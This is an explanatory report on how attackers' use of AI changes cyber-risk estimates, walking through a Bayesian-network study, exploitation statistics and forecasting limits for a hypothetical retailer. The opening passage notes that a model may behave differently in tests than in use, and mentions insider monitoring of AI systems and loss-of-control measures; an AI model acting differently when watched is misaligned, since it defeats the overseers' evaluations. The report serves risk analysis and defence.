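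Anthropic plans to monitor its internal AI development for concerning behaviour by insiders, which it defines as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Google's policy lets it accept the risk from some models if it judges them very unlikely to have the "propensities" that would lead to significant harm. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. Testers can measure it without deciding whether a model wants anything, so it is a practical substitute for motive. But a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Stelling and colleagues also found in 2025 that companies' measures against losing control of AI systems were still mostly research plans.

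A usable profile of an agent would therefore list its assigned task, its measured skills and propensities, how many copies can run and for how long, what it can reach with and without isolation, and who can stop it. The retailer's assistant, for example, answers emails, pays refunds up to a daily cap, and can read every order in the database until somebody restricts the lookup tool. The retailer may be unable to name anyone who can stop the assistant, because nobody is responsible for switching it off overnight.

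## How much does AI in attackers' hands change the likelihoods?

The retailer estimated its likelihoods from what attackers have done so far. If a ransomware gang now has an AI system that finds flaws and writes exploits, those estimates may be too low. The team needs to know which attacks AI helps with most, because the order of work would stay the same if AI raised every likelihood by the same proportion.

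In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how much attackers' use of AI changes the likelihoods. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that other experts can say precisely where they disagree.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

The researchers began by combining attackers, targets and attack methods into scenarios. The attackers follow RAND's levels, from OC1 amateurs to OC5 state operations. The targets come from US and British lists of critical industries, and the methods range from phishing to the sabotage of power grids. They dropped combinations that were rare, unrealistic, too similar to others or unlikely to benefit from AI, which left nine. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, so that the researchers could test whether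 AI lets attackers take on bigger targets.

Each scenario's yearly loss is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success. The researchers first estimated these four factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Most of their data came from the previous two or three years, when few criminals used AI.

To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into MITRE ATT&CK tactics and kept those where failure would ruin the attack. They estimated the chance of success at each tactic, assuming that the attacker had succeeded at the one before, and multiplied the results. They decided against attack trees because a tree describes one particular network and would need far more estimates.

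The researchers then linked these factors to two benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting them. An estimator looks at the hardest task an AI system can do and judges how much a gang with that system would improve on each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For all nine scenarios, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates while playing five different experts.

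A *Bayesian network* combines the estimates. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow wherever the probabilities of one quantity depend on the value of another. Here, arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the yearly loss. A program picks one estimator at random, draws a value for each factor from that estimator's range, and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the example below) to get a range of possible losses. Each repetition uses only one estimator's ranges because someone who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the others.

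### One gang, step by step

The attacker in the scenario the human experts worked on resembles the third actor in the retailer's profiles. A gang of about ten people with about $1 million rents ransomware from a larger criminal group. It breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in a public-facing program, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

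Murray and colleagues estimated the number of such gangs by starting with about 700 *affiliates*, the individuals and gangs that rent ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were the right size, that 40% of those 200 attacked companies of this size, and that 40% of that group both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attacks start with an exploited flaw, which leaves roughly ten gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

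The researchers chose 200 attempts per gang per year after comparing three estimates. A gang's working hours would allow about 150. An estimate based on past successes gave 350, and a gang that wanted one ransom a month would need 400. But the last two figures assume that 10% of attempts succeed technically, while the tactics they modelled give 6.4%. At that rate, the two figures would rise to about 550 and 625, both above the researchers' upper limit of 500.

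The table shows the most likely values for this gang without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI system that can do the hardest benchmark tasks in the study. The values with AI come from the language model's estimates. The chance of success and the yearly loss are products of the other rows, calculated before rounding.

| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
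|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting in) | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other tactics combined, held constant | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
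| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly loss | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The loss per success is the cost of recovery plus the average ransom. The average ransom is low because only about 30% of victims pay. To check the first column, the researchers scaled the gangs' income up to all affiliates and got $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. This supports the total but not the individual factors, since underestimating the number of gangs could cancel out overestimating the success rate.

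With the AI of October 2025, the yearly loss is 2.4 times the baseline. Small gains at five tactics multiply to make an attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed. The number of gangs rises by a factor of 1.2, and attempts per gang and the loss per successful attack each rise by a factor of about 1.1. The researchers calculate each factor's share of the increase by comparing logarithms, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up. On the table's figures, the better chance of success accounts for 57% of the increase and the extra gangs for 21%.

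The ranges are much wider than these differences. With the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of the simulated yearly losses runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

The 10% in the table is a fairer comparison with the baseline of 6.4% than the 1.6% that the paper gives as the most common chance of success in the simulation with this AI. Comparing the 1.6% with the baseline would wrongly suggest that AI makes the gang less likely to succeed. The baseline multiplies the most likely value for each tactic, but in most simulated attacks at least one tactic comes out well below its most likely value, which lowers the product.

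The increase could change the order in which the retailer fixes its flaws. Successful attacks become about 2.1 times as frequent, and each also causes a higher loss. The team gave vulnerability C, the flaw in the login server, an invented 2% monthly chance of a successful attack. If the increase in frequency applied to C, that chance would rise to about 4.2%, just above the 4% at which C overtakes B, the web shop flaw, in expected loss. If AI doubled the chance for B as well, B would stay ahead, and the team would lose more for every day it left either flaw open.

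### Nine scenarios and no clear pattern

The AI of October 2025 raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It gives the most help to the lone amateur who sends phishing emails and redirects invoice payments, because language models already write personalised emails and research their recipients well. Apart from that case, Murray and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI.

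The factor that contributes most to the increase, out of the four, varies by scenario. It is never the number of attempts, since more attacks also mean more chances of getting caught. The tactics that matter most are execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation, although attackers do worse at initial access in some scenarios.

The evidence that AI helps attackers take on bigger victims is mixed. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increases the number of gangs that attack small companies but hardly changes the number that attack large ones. More state groups attack large power companies, but successful attacks increase less at those companies than at small power companies.

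In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the expected loss falls. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but some of the fall comes from how the average is calculated. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the baseline values are 1, 10 and 100, the average is 23.5. If the language model's values are 5, 12 and 25, the most likely value is higher, but the average falls to 13 because the range is narrower. The researchers noticed that the model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so a fall in these scenarios is weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

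### Does a good test score make a good burglar?

No data connects success at a benchmark task with success in a real attack, so the whole calculation depends on the estimators' judgement. For some factors, the benchmark is only very loosely related to what is being estimated. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how well a gang would extort a ransom, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the gang's encryption. They admit that neither of their benchmarks suits this step, and many of the human experts found it hard to draw any conclusion from the puzzles.

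Some obstacles aren't technical. One expert pointed out that the ransomware group LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, which they would need however skilled they were with exploits. Others replied that newcomers could instead use old, freely available ransomware code, though victims may not take a threat from an unknown gang seriously.

The researchers also used a rough shortcut to turn a score into a level of ability. They ranked BountyBench's 47 tasks by difficulty, largely with the help of language models. The best system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to do the fourteen easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those fourteen, plus three much harder ones. A gang needs only one working exploit, so three hard successes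 might matter more to it than a dozen easy ones.

The model also assumes that attackers can use an AI system with no safeguards and that defenders don't improve, both of which raise the estimates. But it leaves out new kinds of attack, which lowers them.

### Human and simulated experts

The language model's estimates can be compared with human ones only for the scenario above. For probabilities, they were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they were up to 70% lower. If the estimates for both gangs and attempts were 70% lower, the yearly loss would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, or less than a tenth. The human experts expected much larger increases in total loss, in places by more than a factor of ten, so the 2.4 above is at the low end.

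The human estimates weren't obviously better. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. The language model's estimates had a problem too, because the chance of successful execution in the table is slightly lower with the stronger AI, which makes little sense if that system can do everything the weaker one can.

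The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but one language model played all five, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Agreement between the model and the human experts wouldn't prove either right, because nobody has compared the estimates with later attacks.

### The benchmarks have aged

The middle column of the table describes AI systems that solved about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The researchers knew the 12.5% figure was already out of date, because nobody had added newer models to the BountyBench rankings.

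AI has improved a lot since then. In the scenario about large power companies, the language model's reasoning repeatedly relied on the assumption that AI at the time couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. The last column may therefore be closer to the present than the middle one, but it isn't an upper limit. Once an AI system can do the hardest tasks in a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure further progress, so the estimated loss stops rising even if attackers keep getting better.

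The baseline also goes out of date. LockBit's affiliates received about $30,000 per ransom in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after a police operation. That one-year drop is larger than most of the effects the researchers attribute to AI.

### What the counts of exploited flaws show

VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 seem to point the other way. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI tools, or 1.3%. Over the same period, newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, produced more than 23,000 findings. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these had led to 126 published CVEs, only one of which attackers had exploited.

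These figures are useful for judging how well AI finds flaws, but they don't measure how much it helps attackers. Somebody reported each of the 1,061 flaws, often so that the maker could fix it, so the count leaves out any flaw that a criminal found with AI and kept secret. VulnCheck's list also counts exploited flaws rather than attacks. The ransomware gang in the scenario uses known flaws, so it could attack twice as many companies without adding any flaws to the list.

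The match between 1.3% and 1.4% is also partly luck. The 1.3% is the share of flaws in a fixed group that attackers have exploited so far, while the 1.4% divides newly exploited flaws, some of them years old, by newly published ones. With only 14 cases, sampling error alone means the long-run rate for similar AI-discovered flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

Google's threat intelligence team reported in September that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. The team also said that AI is changing the types of vulnerability people find and their typical risk. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in July, roughly five times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement.

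Exploitation has grown much more slowly than disclosure. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures*, using data from the insurer Beazley's security company, reports that new disclosures rose by 36% in the second quarter, while additions to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog rose by only 10%. The ways attackers got into organisations changed little.

It may be too early to see the effect, though, because VulnCheck's data end in June, and more than half of the roughly 100,900 CVEs that had appeared by 21 November came out after that. The US vulnerability database had recorded only 45,207 flaws by 27 July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026).

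### Hours, days or months?

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* reports a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, down from 120 days in 2025. Other accounts describe exploitation within days or hours. Rapid7, another security company, writes that attackers often exploited serious new flaws within days in 2025. These claims can all be true because they measure different things.

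Suppose attackers exploited ten flaws, and the first attack on each came this many days after publication: −90, −10, 0, 1, 20, 140, 200, 300, 500 and 900. The numbers are invented, and a minus sign means that the attack came first. Several quite different summaries are correct:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Fastest attack after publication | Within hours |
| Share attacked on or before the day of publication | 30% |
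| Median for all ten | 80 days |
| Average for all ten | 196 days |
| Median for those attacked within a month | 0 days |

An average can be negative if it includes enough zero-days. The start and end points also matter. A maker may release a patch before or after the CVE appears, and Rapid7's median, which also fell in 2025, ends at the KEV listing instead of the first attack. That median covers only flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more.

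A median can fall without attackers getting faster. If nobody had noticed the attack after 900 days, the median would be 20 days for the other nine attacks, instead of 80 for all ten. VulnCheck's other figures show little sign of a rush in the first month. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, about the same number as before, even though many more flaws were available. The share that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

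All these medians leave out the flaws that nobody exploits. Half of exploited flaws now have their first confirmed exploitation within 80 days, though The Decoder wrote that this was true of half of all flaws. A retailer that took that claim literally would expect attackers to exploit tens of thousands of this year's CVEs.

### When forecasts learn from the wrong past

EPSS and similar forecasts assume that the signs that preceded exploitation in the past will precede it again. With AI, attackers can exploit a vulnerability that shows none of those signs, and the signs can also appear without any exploitation following.

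Public exploit code is one such sign. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 2025's CVEs and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. Suppose 100 flaws have public exploit code and attackers exploit 20 of them. A forecasting model trained on this data would give a flaw with public code a 20% chance of exploitation. If AI tools then produce code for another 100 flaws, and attackers exploit only one of those, the true share falls to 21 in 200, or 10.5%, and the model's forecasts are almost twice as high as they should be. Version 5 of EPSS recognises exploit code better, which may help.

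The opposite error, scoring flaws too low, is more dangerous. If attackers can have an AI system write a private exploit soon after a patch comes out, they no longer need to wait for public code. A threat model that lowers a flaw's likelihood score because no public code exists will then underestimate the risk. Some attackers already manage without public code, since about a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. That doesn't show that AI wrote the exploits, because skilled gangs have long written or bought their own.

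Retraining a model on new data corrects such errors, but only after the attacks have happened and sensors have recorded them. Until then, a security team could watch for several signs that attackers' behaviour had changed:

| Sign of a change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Attackers exploit more low-scoring flaws than the forecasts imply | EPSS's developers have published no calibration figures |
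| Early exploitation grows as fast as the number of new flaws | About 200 within 31 days, roughly steady |
| Attackers use AI-discovered flaws more often than others | 1.3%, close to the overall figure |
| Attackers move to different products | Website content management systems are still the top target, with a third of cases |

The first sign is the most direct. In the earlier example of perfect calibration, attackers exploited 100 of the 10,000 flaws with a score of 0.01. If they instead exploited 180 each month for several months, chance would be a poor explanation. But even people with access to the private exploitation records would miss a change that made attacks harder to detect.

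### Does AI favour defenders or attackers?

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the report, thinks that frontier AI currently gives defenders the advantage, because software makers can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals know about them. According to The Next Web, he calls AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The record numbers of patches give his view some support. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and attackers can't exploit those flaws on systems that have the update.

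In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described a different trend, in which attackers were moving from early experiments with generative AI to using it on an industrial scale. GTG-1002 used Claude, and Google believes an attacker developed a zero-day exploit with AI. These cases show what attackers can do, but not how many do it. Murray and colleagues also expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

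Much of the disagreement is about what happens after someone finds a flaw. Garrity's argument covers software makers, who can act on a discovery at once, but their customers still have to install the patch. British authorities have observed that criminals study new patches to work out what was wrong, and that an exploit is usually available on criminal forums within a week. AI could shorten that time. Organisations already leave most flaws in the KEV catalog unfixed or only partly fixed, and Tenable notes that the number they had to patch grew by nearly 50% in 2025.

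If VulnCheck's 200 early cases include those from before publication, attackers had started using about 40% of the 495 exploited flaws by day 31, so a retailer that takes a month to patch would be too late for those. Meeting CISA's three-day deadline for every flaw would put the retailer ahead of some of these attacks, but it would still be late for the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication. It needs other defences for those, such as a database account that can't read every customer's record.
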